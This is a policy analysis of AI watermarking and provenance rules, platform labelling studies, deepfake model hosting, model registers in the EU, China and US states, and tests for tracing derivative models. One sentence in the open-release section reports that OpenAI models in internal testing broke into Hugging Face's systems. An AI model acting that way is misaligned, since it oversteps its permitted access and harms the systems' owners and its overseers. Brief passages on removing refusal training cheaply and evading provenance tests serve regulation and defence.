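Hosting sites already ban some models under their own terms of service. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined how well this worked by searching Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for derivative models trained to depict a particular real person. It found almost 35,000, mostly on Civitai, with a total of almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. About 96% of the models depicted women, and many of the descriptions signalled that the model was meant for sexual images. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

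Making such a derivative took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a home computer with a powerful graphics card. Its maker still needed somewhere to publish it, and Civitai hosted most of those in the study. The study covered only two sites, so it does not show how many such models people exchanged elsewhere. But a rule that changed Civitai's conduct would have affected a large part of the public supply.

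Payment companies changed what Civitai hosts before any hosting law did. In May 2025, Civitai lost its card processor and banned models and images that depict real people. Card payments were harder for Civitai to replace than models, since few companies process cards and most of those avoid sites with a reputation for sexual deepfakes.

In July 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported that people had uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face. That is about one-seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had found, although the two counts used different methods. Other removed models may have moved to private groups or smaller sites, and Civitai could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

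Publishing a model resembles both of the earlier cases of displacement. Copying a file, like moving a bank deposit, costs almost nothing, and the copy works just as well on another site. But the publisher needs people to find the model, as the companies on the OTC Bulletin Board needed investors, and a model on an obscure site loses the visitors who would have come across it by browsing. This may protect a student from classmates who would have tried a model because it was easy to find, but it does much less against someone already looking for one.

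### The case against making hosts responsible

Open-source developers in Europe objected that marks in weights are difficult to build and of limited use, and the same objection applies in California. Hosting sites could add that they can't test every upload, because people can publish derivatives faster than a site can generate sample pictures from them. A site could still do useful checks by asking uploaders whether their model adds a mark, displaying the answer, and testing the most downloaded models. Some uploaders would lie, but a false answer would give the site a clear reason to remove the model. WITNESS proposed similar checks for Europe.

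A more serious objection is that the law burdens the wrong people. Because SB 1000 removed the user threshold, a student who publishes an image model may have to provide a tool that reads its marks, while a developer who wants to help people deceive others can publish abroad under a false name. The law reduces this burden by letting developers direct users to somebody else's tool if it can read their marks. That helps if widely shared tools exist and the student's model can carry a mark.

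The remaining argument is that if sites that obey California law withdraw unmarked models, people can download them from a site in another country. The Civitai case suggests that some models would move within weeks. Whether the rule would still be worth having depends on how many people follow the models to other sites. Counts of uploaded models can't measure that. Download figures from before and after January 2027 would be better evidence, especially if they included the sites that gained users.

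### What platforms and camera makers must do

California's duties on large platforms also begin on January 1, 2027. They apply to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and search engines that had more than two million unique monthly users in the preceding year. These platforms must check content for provenance information, tell users when that information identifies the content as AI-generated or recorded by a camera, and let users inspect the information.

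The governor signed a second amendment, AB 2713, on the same day as SB 1000. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), platforms may not knowingly remove provenance information, as far as technically feasible, but the bill places no such duty on their users. This ban is narrower than the one described in Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), which describes the new laws as "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark". Platforms can also ignore marks that don't follow widely adopted standards. If a developer uses an unusual watermark, there may be no platform that reads it, so SB 1000 requires AI companies to use marks compatible with recognised standards.

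These duties help viewers who wouldn't think to use a detector, but only if the video still carries a mark. If the mayoral video comes from a downloaded model that adds no mark, the platform finds no mark and has met its duty. California does not require it to look for other signs that AI made the video.

Manufacturers must make cameras, phones and voice recorders attach provenance information to recordings by default if the devices are first produced for sale in California on or after January 1, 2028. The information must include the manufacturer, the device, and the time and date. Older devices are exempt, so for years a large share of genuine recordings will still have no proof of origin.

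### Marked posts that platforms did not label

Several large platforms promised to label AI content before any law required it. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested them by publishing 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled only about 30%.

Some missing labels may not have been the platform's fault, because a platform can't read a mark that the generator never added. A *Washington Post* test in October 2025 is clearer on this point because its reporters used a video from OpenAI's Sora, which attached signed metadata. They uploaded it to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. YouTube put the notice in the video's description, where many people would not look.

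These failures greatly reduce what a marking duty can achieve. In the earlier example of 1,000 deceptive videos a month, 600 would carry a mark if every commercial service complied. If platforms labelled 30% of those, viewers would see a label on 180. Raising that rate to 90% would add 360 labelled videos without any change to the models, but it would not help with the 400 videos made with downloaded models.

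That makes platforms a promising place to enforce the law. There are few of them, they have much to lose, and an outsider can repeat Indicator's test for the price of some subscriptions. The 2025 results are a useful baseline for California's duties, but they don't show that such duties fail, because the platforms were acting under voluntary promises.

### Challenges in court and Congress

The Transparency Act seems to have faced no court challenge by early December 2026, but other California laws on AI and deepfakes have. Legal proceedings have blocked two of the state's laws on election deepfakes, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. One required large platforms to remove or label certain content before elections, and the other banned people from distributing some of it. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, asked a federal court to suspend a California disclosure law that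 requires developers to describe their training data, but the court refused. The case then went to the Ninth Circuit appeals court, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

Congress could override the Act. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed pre-empting state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September senators were negotiating a bill that would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith expects the November elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now but thinks they could lead to a federal standard. A hosting site therefore has to prepare for January without knowing how long the rule will last.

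### China's three kinds of notice

Since September 1, 2025, China has required AI services to put a visible or audible label on content that could mislead people, and a hidden mark in the file's metadata that identifies the service. A mandatory national standard sets the details. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, the standard covers text, images, audio, video and virtual environments, and specifies, for example, a label's size, how long it stays on screen and how fast a voice must read it.

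A user can ask a service for a file without the visible label, though the hidden mark stays in the file. The service may agree if it has explained the user's own duty to label the content, but it must keep a record for at least six months.

Platforms must then sort what people upload. Unlike California's platforms, they can't stop when they find no mark.

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
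|---|---|
| A hidden mark in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden mark, but the uploader declares that AI made it | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

People who publish AI-generated content must declare it and must not maliciously remove or forge marks. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content and check how those apps label it. But the rules apply mainly to services, so a developer who only publishes weights probably has no labelling duty, much as in the EU.

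The last row of the table could apply to a video made at home with a downloaded model. Its maker may have added no mark and may lie when uploading it, yet the platform must still act if it detects traces of AI. Detecting such traces produces more errors than reading a mark. Suppose people upload a million unmarked and undeclared videos, 50,000 of which are AI-generated. If the platform's software detects 70% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it attaches the notice to 35,000 AI-generated videos and 19,000 genuine ones. More than a third of the flagged videos are then genuine, and 15,000 AI-generated videos have no notice.

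The word "suspected" warns viewers about such errors, but platforms have an incentive to overuse it because Chinese authorities are more likely to punish them for a fake that spreads without a notice than for a notice on a genuine video. Viewers may then dismiss real footage of an accident or a corrupt official.

In February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, said the authorities had acted against 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. The authorities therefore enforce the rules against users as well as companies, but these figures don't show what share of unlabelled content the campaign reached, or how much came from downloaded models. An independent test like Indicator's, with marked and unmarked videos posted to Chinese platforms, would give a better idea of how often the three notices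 appear when they should.

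## What readers infer when a mark or label is missing

On a platform that never labels AI content, viewers can infer nothing from a missing label. Once the platform labels some of it, they may start to assume that an unlabelled video is real. Whether they are right depends on how much AI content escapes the label, and therefore on what noncompliant actors do.

### How much a missing mark should change a viewer's mind

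Suppose half of 1,000 videos are AI-generated. Tools that comply with a marking rule made 400 of the 500 AI videos, and 360 of those still carry their mark when they reach viewers. That leaves 640 unmarked videos, of which 500 are genuine and 140 are AI-generated. For a viewer who finds no mark, the chance that a video is AI-generated is therefore 140 out of 640, or about 22%, compared with 50% before checking.

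In general, let a be the share of items made with AI, c the share of those made with complying tools, and s the chance that a mark survives. If detectors never find a mark on genuine content, the probability that an unmarked item is AI-generated is:

P(AI | no mark) = a(1 − cs) / (1 − acs)

The top of the fraction is the share of all items that are AI-generated and unmarked, and the bottom is the share that are unmarked for any reason. Because c and s appear only as a product, a platform stripping half the marks does as much harm as half the AI content escaping the rule.

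Viewers most need help with videos that someone may have made to deceive them, but people who want to deceive have a reason to avoid complying tools. Suppose half of 1,000 videos that seem to show politicians doing something disgraceful are fake. Complying tools made only 100 of the 500 fakes, and 90 of those keep their mark. The other 410 fakes and the 500 real videos are unmarked, so the chance that an unmarked video is fake is 45%, only slightly lower than the 50% chance before the viewer checked for a mark.

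| Situation | a | c | s | Chance that an unmarked item is AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All videos | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 22% |
| Videos that may be deceptive | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 45% |
| Every tool complies | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Every tool complies, but half the marks are lost | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Most videos are AI-generated | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 72% |

The first two rows can both be true of one platform. Suppose it hosts 10,000 AI videos, 500 of them deceptive, and complying tools made 7,900 of the harmless ones and 100 of the deceptive ones. A regulator could correctly report that complying tools made 80% of the AI videos, but a viewer who relied on that figure to judge the mayoral video would be about half as suspicious as she should be.

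### What the platforms labelled in 2026

A mark helps a viewer who never uses a detector only if the platform turns it into a label, so s has to include that step. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 realistic pictures and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in September. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%, although 15 of the 17 files carried a signal that free tools could read. The rate ranged from 41% on X to 82% on Instagram. If half of all items are AI-generated, s is 0.61 and c is 0.8, an unlabelled item has a 34% chance of being AI-generated.

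They also collected public posts with keywords such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and examined 400 of them by hand. They judged 43 to be deepfakes, and the platforms had labelled 14 of those. A post in this sample therefore had an 11% chance of being a deepfake, and still about 8% if it had no label. The numbers are small, and the researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. AI-generated content in general was labelled more often. Across all 500 posts they examined, including some found through keywords such as "madewithai", 58% of the AI-generated content carried a label or another visible notice.

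### Headlines without a warning

Few readers do this arithmetic, and much of what is known about how they respond comes from research on fact-checking. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 Americans 24 news headlines, half of them false. One group saw a warning that fact-checkers disputed six of the 12 false headlines, and the other group saw no warnings. On a scale from 0 to 1, a warning lowered a headline's perceived accuracy by about 0.03. In the group that saw warnings, the unmarked headlines gained about 0.01 compared with the other group, whether they were true or false. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, more than a fifth answered that someone had checked and verified the headline.

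Pennycook and colleagues show mathematically that a perfectly rational reader would also trust unflagged headlines more. If fact-checkers examine some headlines and flag the false ones, an unflagged headline may have been checked and passed. The inference is reasonable on average, but it also raises trust in every false headline that the fact-checkers never reached.

The effect was larger in a second experiment, with 1,568 people who were willing to share political news online. A red "FALSE" stamp appeared on three-quarters of the false headlines. Participants who saw no stamps would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. In the group with stamps, the figure was 16.1% for stamped headlines and 36.2% for unstamped false headlines.

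A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true headlines. These participants were slightly less willing to share an unstamped headline than people who saw no stamps were, presumably because they did not take a missing stamp as approval.

### Pictures without an AI label

An AI label describes how someone made a picture, not whether the accompanying claim is true, so it might not have the same side effect as a fact-checker's warning. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this on 877 Instagram users in Germany in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026). Each user saw 12 posts, six of them with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures, and rated how likely the event shown was to have really happened. One group saw no labels. The other two saw labels on three of the six AI pictures, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other.

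Both labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Belief in unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. Among these, belief rose by 0.024 for genuine photographs and 0.011 for AI pictures, though the increase for AI pictures could have been chance.

Some of this extra trust was justified. With half the posts AI-generated and half of those labelled, the formula gives a one-in-three chance that an unlabelled post is AI-generated, down from one in two. A viewer who knew only those proportions should have become much more trusting than these participants did. But the participants didn't know the proportions, and they could look for flaws in the pictures.

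Other experiments found effects of different sizes. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in total, in which partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI pictures. Seeing labels on some pictures made later unlabelled ones seem more authentic, but it also made people more sceptical in general, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

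A different problem arises when a real photograph illustrates a false claim. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU, with six posts for each combination of a real or AI-generated picture and a true or false claim. One group saw no labels, and another saw a correct label on every AI picture. A third saw labeling that was wrong for one in three pictures, so some AI pictures had no label and some real photographs had one.

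Participants recognised false claims with AI pictures slightly more often when the pictures had labels (84.9% of the time) than when they did not (82.1%). But people in the groups with labels were also more likely to believe false claims with real photographs, and less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels.

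Better compliance would not solve this, because someone who reposts an old flood photograph with a new caption has no AI use to disclose. The post would be unlabelled even if c and s were both 1. Participants also followed the labels without fully trusting them. In the group where every label was correct, 67% reported noticing unlabelled AI pictures, although there were none. The question may have prompted some of these answers.

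### Labels with little effect, and true content that loses trust

Labels seem to matter more for pictures that serve as evidence of an event than for written arguments. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels reduced belief in the claims conveyed by misleading AI pictures by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which AI-written messages about public policy shifted the views of 1,601 Americans by almost ten percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label naming an AI or a human author, 92% believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it. This may be because readers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, whereas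 a picture is poor evidence of an event if AI generated it.

Even for pictures, the benefit is uncertain. In *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025) showed 1,018 Dutch participants false AI pictures about climate change and immigration. They compared AI labels, fact-checkers' labels and community notes, in which other users add context. Overall, the three did not differ significantly in effectiveness, although community notes worked best for immigration. The researchers concluded that labelling had limited impact.

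Labels can also reduce trust in accurate content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that readers doubted labelled headlines even when the headlines were true or written by a person, because they assumed AI had done all the work. In *The Unintended Consequences*, people were less willing to believe and share labelled posts even when the claims were true. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made false science posts more credible and correct ones less so. The finding about false posts conflicts with most of the other experiments, so it deserves little weight until someone repeats it.

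The loss of trust gives honest people a reason to avoid labels. A local newspaper that illustrates a true story with a labelled AI picture may lose readers' trust, while a competitor that uses an unmarked picture from a downloaded model does not. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that labels can also reduce engagement with a post. If creators respond by switching to tools that don't add marks, c falls for harmless content as well, and a missing mark becomes even less informative.

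### How many fakes need a label

Partial labelling reduces average belief in fakes only if it covers a large enough share of them. Suppose a label lowers belief in a fake by w, belief in each unlabelled fake rises by u, and a share t of fakes are labelled. Average belief in fakes then falls if tw is greater than (1 − t)u, or equivalently if t is greater than u/(u + w).

In Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment, which measured willingness to share, w was 13.7 percentage points and u was 6.4, so at least 32% of false headlines needed a stamp. Their first experiment gives a threshold of 26%. Pawelczyk and colleagues' estimates for AI pictures give only 11%, although their figure for u is uncertain. The platforms labelled 33% of the deepfakes about war, floods and similar subjects in Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample, slightly above the highest threshold. On these numbers, partial labelling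 probably makes people somewhat less likely to believe deepfakes on average.

These thresholds are rough. The experiments put warnings or labels on half or three-quarters of the false or AI-generated items, and viewers who saw labels less often might infer less from their absence, which would lower u. The calculation also leaves out true posts that lose trust and real photographs with false captions. An average can also hide the most harmful cases. For example, the mayoral video made at home carries no label, so w does not apply to it, but it may gain u from the labels on other people's videos.

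Partial labelling is most useful for pictures that circulate without their original captions and whose makers weren't trying to hide anything. It does little for written arguments or on platforms where viewers rarely notice labels. It is most likely to mislead when viewers see many labels, assume the platform catches nearly everything, and then see a fake whose maker deliberately avoided tools that follow the labelling rules.

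Telling viewers that some content goes unlabelled may not prevent the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persisted even when researchers explained the labelling policy. In Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment, for example, participants had read that unchecked headlines would carry no stamp.

### Signing genuine recordings instead

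The "TRUE" stamps suggest marking genuine content as well, which a camera or publisher can do by attaching signed metadata to each file. YouTube already shows a "Captured with a camera" notice on some videos with this metadata, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues.

This makes deception harder than marking AI output does, because a person who runs an open-weight model can avoid a mark by leaving out one step. Passing the mayoral video off as a signed recording would take more effort. Its maker would have to steal a camera's secret key, find a publisher willing to sign the video, or play it on a good screen and film it with a signing camera. A forged signature also identifies a device or publisher, so once someone exposes the fake, others can stop trusting that key.

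A signature proves less than viewers may think. It can show that a record is unchanged but not that the scene was genuine, so a real camera would also sign a video of two actors exchanging an envelope (*Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, 2026). The main standard for these records comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the standard's security and advised against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence.

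Signing is also far from universal. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the first consumer camera to sign its pictures was Leica's M11-P in October 2023, and most uploads remove the record. There seems to be no public count of how many cameras or news outlets sign their work. The coalition lets people look up which products conform to its standard, but not how many people use them. California's rule for new cameras and phones doesn't start until 2028.

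If no fake has a valid signature, the chance that an unsigned item is AI-generated is a/(1 − (1 − a)k), where a is the share of all items that are AI-generated and k is the share of genuine recordings whose signature reaches the viewer. The table applies this formula to 500 genuine and 500 AI-generated videos.

| Genuine videos with a signature | Chance that an unsigned video is AI-generated | Genuine videos without a signature |
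|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 475 |
| 50% | 67% | 250 |
| 95% | 95% | 25 |

Viewers learn almost nothing from a missing signature when few cameras sign, so a faker can simply post an unsigned video. Once nearly all cameras sign, viewers have reason to suspect an unsigned video, just as used-car buyers who know that every seller has a certificate would suspect one who doesn't show it.

### People whose cameras do not sign

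In the last row of the table, a viewer who rejects every unsigned video will be right 95% of the time, but will also reject 25 genuine ones. Some of those might come from people with old phones, and others from a witness who filmed a police beating and removed the record to avoid being identified. These people have done nothing wrong, but they lose credibility because others have adopted signatures.

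Some experiments suggest that readers would not trust unlabeled content. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants' average trust rating for the writers of online comments was 3.69 when a label named a human author, 2.93 when it named an AI, and 2.83 when there was no label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes an experiment in which people distrusted Airbnb profiles attributed to AI only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) argues that Amazon has such a mixture, and that any book there without verifiable provenance can attract suspicion.

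Readers already have this suspicion about genuine photographs. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI picture. Many participants thought that even the real photograph was AI-generated. Demand for the outlet's newsletter was about ten percentage points lower among participants who believed the picture was AI-generated, even when it was real. People who already disliked the outlet may have been more likely to suspect the picture, so the belief may not have caused the whole difference. A notice based on a camera's signature might reassure some of these readers.

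Researchers still know little about how people respond to a mixture of signed and unsigned content, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists this among the questions that need study. Until most genuine recordings carry signatures, a platform could label unsigned content "origin unknown" instead of attaching a warning. That would be fairer to the witness with an old phone, but the mayoral video would get the same neutral label.

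## Registers of AI models

A valid signature identifies the camera or publisher that signed one recording, while a model register lets an authority identify who is responsible for a model that could produce millions of recordings. A register might list the model that made the mayoral video, but not the video itself.

### What an authority learns from an entry

In the EU, developers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission, which must publish a list of those models. The notification contains little information. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer reports how many arithmetic operations the training takes, to two significant figures, and how it estimated that number.

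The Commission's AI Office can use that number to identify which developers to question, though the number doesn't measure what a model can do. Developers of listed models must test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

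The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24 and asked developers of the most advanced models extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu's legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received a request. The Office also accepts third-party reports through one confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

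In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that documents alone won't give the Office enough information, because developers still decide for themselves what counts as safe and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these decisions so that outsiders could compare them across companies.

A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission can have a model withdrawn or recalled in extreme cases (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

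### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can change this threshold as technology develops. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model passes the threshold or it becomes known that the model will.

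Developers usually know how much computation training will take before it begins, because they have to reserve the computers. The guidelines therefore call for an estimate of the total in advance. If a company works out on March 1 that its next model will take 2 × 10²⁵ operations, it has until March 15 to give notice, even if training lasts until summer.

Outsiders can check some of these estimates. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. Training a model with 40 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 45 trillion tokens, it would take 1.08 × 10²⁵, and the developer would have to notify. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, so a developer who wanted to understate the computation would have to lie about the amount of text. Closed models are harder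 to check because both numbers may be secret.

Such estimates are still often uncertain. The Act sets no figure for when a model counts as general-purpose, but the Commission's non-binding guidelines use more than 10²³ operations as a rough sign. When the guidelines came out in 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might be above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

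If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can list the model itself and fine the developer. The developer's duties date from when the model passed the threshold, so failing to notify doesn't delay them. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than its training suggests, but it must meet its duties while the Commission decides. It can't get the model off the list by pointing to safeguards, which is sensible for open weights in particular because whoever downloads them can remove the safeguards.

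The rules are less clear for a model that a company never releases. The Act's definition excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, and the Huxiu commentary argues that many duties may therefore not apply to them. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were still in internal testing. The Commission asks companies to notify it before training ends, so it learns of some of these models early, but a company could say that it has no plans to release a model.

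### How the EU treats open releases

Developers of free and open-source models trained with under 10²⁵ operations are exempt from preparing technical documents for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU don't need a representative there. All of these developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

Above the threshold, the exemption no longer applies, and the developer must notify the Commission like any other. This makes sense for a register, because the authority can't learn from published weights who will answer its questions or what the developer's safety tests found.

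The exemption also requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model without paying. A licence limited to research doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires companies with many users to get extra permission. MiniMax's licence for its H3 video model wouldn't qualify either, because it excludes whole countries.

Excluding Europe may still exempt MiniMax from these duties. Under the guidelines, a foreign developer that clearly bars its model from the EU market is not responsible if someone else brings it in. If H3 counts as a general-purpose model and a German company builds it into an app despite the licence, that company would normally be treated as the model's provider. It would then have to document the model's training, which it knows nothing about.

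Whoever uploads a model to a hosting site is the model's provider, not the site. But the provider's duty covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which probably leaves out many hobbyists.

### When a modified model needs its own entry

Most people who publish a derivative don't have to register it. The guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's capabilities or risks. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third as much computation as went into the original.

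Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes the weights, and someone else fine-tunes it with 10²¹ operations. The fine-tuning would have to use about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 6,600 times as many, for the new version to get its own entry on the Commission's list. If 5,000 people each fine-tuned the model with 10²¹ operations, the list would still have one entry for all 5,001 versions.

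A modifier who doesn't know how much computation went into the original model, and can't estimate it, uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model on the list, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³. Anyone who passes the threshold when modifying a listed model must notify the Commission and take on all the duties that apply to listed models.

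The European Commission's guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training computation. The Commission chose a proportion because training on the same data takes more computation for a larger model, so a fixed number would have been stricter for people who modify large models. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way for most developers to build on existing models without extra paperwork.

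This test is weak because a small amount of training can greatly change a model's risk. A developer may spend months teaching a model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, and someone else may undo much of that with a tiny fraction of the computation. The underlying criterion in the guidelines is whether the risk changed significantly, so a lawyer could argue that this person needs an entry. However, the FAQ mentions only the one-third test, and a modifier could reasonably rely on it.

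There are already far too many derivatives for officials to review one by one. In September 2025 Alibaba counted more than 170,000 derivatives of its Qwen models alone. Public counts usually rely on uploaders to name the original model, so they miss private derivatives and those whose makers hide their origin.

A developer's own updates don't need new entries either, because the guidelines treat everything a company does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. In September the Commission would not say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU, according to KIberblick.

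The EU will also register AI systems by what people use them for. From December 2, 2027, rules for high-risk systems will apply to a list of uses that includes recruitment and border control. Providers must enter a system with a listed use in a database even if they conclude that it is not high-risk, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone who modifies a system so that it becomes high-risk may become its provider. A company that fine-tunes an open model to rank job applicants would therefore have to register, however little computation it used. The register will not include people who fine-tune the same model to write phishing emails, because they will not report themselves.

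### China registers services

Whether a generative AI service must file in China depends on how it could affect public opinion, not on computation. The duty applies to services with "public opinion attributes" or the ability to mobilise people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Separate rules on synthetic media extend the duty to some companies that supply the technology to such services, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law-firm overview by 解, 任 and 周 (2026).

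In China, companies file their services with the national internet regulator. An app that only calls a model already on file goes through a simpler registration with a local office. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so the number of registered apps more than doubled in ten months. The newest filings include three services that run on phones, which shows that a service can be on the register even if it processes data on the user's own device.

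Every app must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number. Users, app stores and competitors can then notice a missing number and check a suspicious one against the public list. The regulator can also see which apps depend on a model and contact their developers if the model proves faulty. The EU's list of advanced models does not link models to apps in this way.

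A person who runs downloaded weights at home offers no service, so they have nothing to file. The same is probably true of someone who only uploads a derivative model. China's register covers much more of what ordinary people use than the EU's list does, but neither would identify the maker of the mayoral video.

### State rules in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which left reporting rules largely to the states.

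California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, also covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It creates no public register. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

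SB 53 counts both original and later training toward its computation threshold, but it covers a developer only if that developer itself used, or plans to use, enough computation to meet the threshold. Someone who uses 10²¹ operations to further train another company's model is therefore not covered, even if the original training took 10²⁶.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, comes closer to a register. Large developers must file a statement identifying themselves and their owners with a new office in the state's financial regulator. An Illinois law covers companies still developing a model, according to Huxiu, but the main disclosure duties in California and Illinois begin when a company deploys the model.

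| Scheme | What triggers a filing | A derivative made with little computation |
|---|---|---|
| EU list of advanced models | Training with more than 10²⁵ operations | No new entry |
| EU database of high-risk systems | A listed use, such as recruitment | Entry if someone supplies it for that use |
| China's filing system | A public service that could influence opinion | Entry if someone offers such a service |
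| California's SB 53 | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | No report |

### Testing whether one model descends from another

An authority that finds a harmful derivative may want to know which registered model it came from. The derivative's maker may not say, but the authority can often identify the parent by comparing the derivative's weights with those of registered models. Developers set a model's weights to random numbers before training, so two models trained separately from scratch should not have matching patterns in their individual weights, while a derivative keeps many small similarities to its parent.

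*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test that anyone with both sets of weights can run. A network's internal units have no natural order, so shuffling them while keeping their connections intact produces an equally plausible copy that behaves the same. The test compares the suspected child with the parent and with many shuffled copies of the parent. If the models are unrelated, the chance that the original parent matches better than all of 99 shuffled copies is 1 in 100. More copies allow a smaller error rate.

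The researchers tested this on all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. It also worked after long fine-tuning. An evader can defeat this version by shuffling the child model's units, so the researchers built a second version that first matches the units of the two models. It found related parts even after a developer had removed sections of a model or retrained single layers from scratch. The second version does not give an exact error rate, though in their experiments it behaved as if it did.

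The weights of a suspected derivative are not available if it runs behind a commercial service. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers. It gives the suspected derivative and the original model the same prompts and checks whether they choose the same next word significantly more often than unrelated models do. On more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. The largest model tested had only 4 billion parameters.

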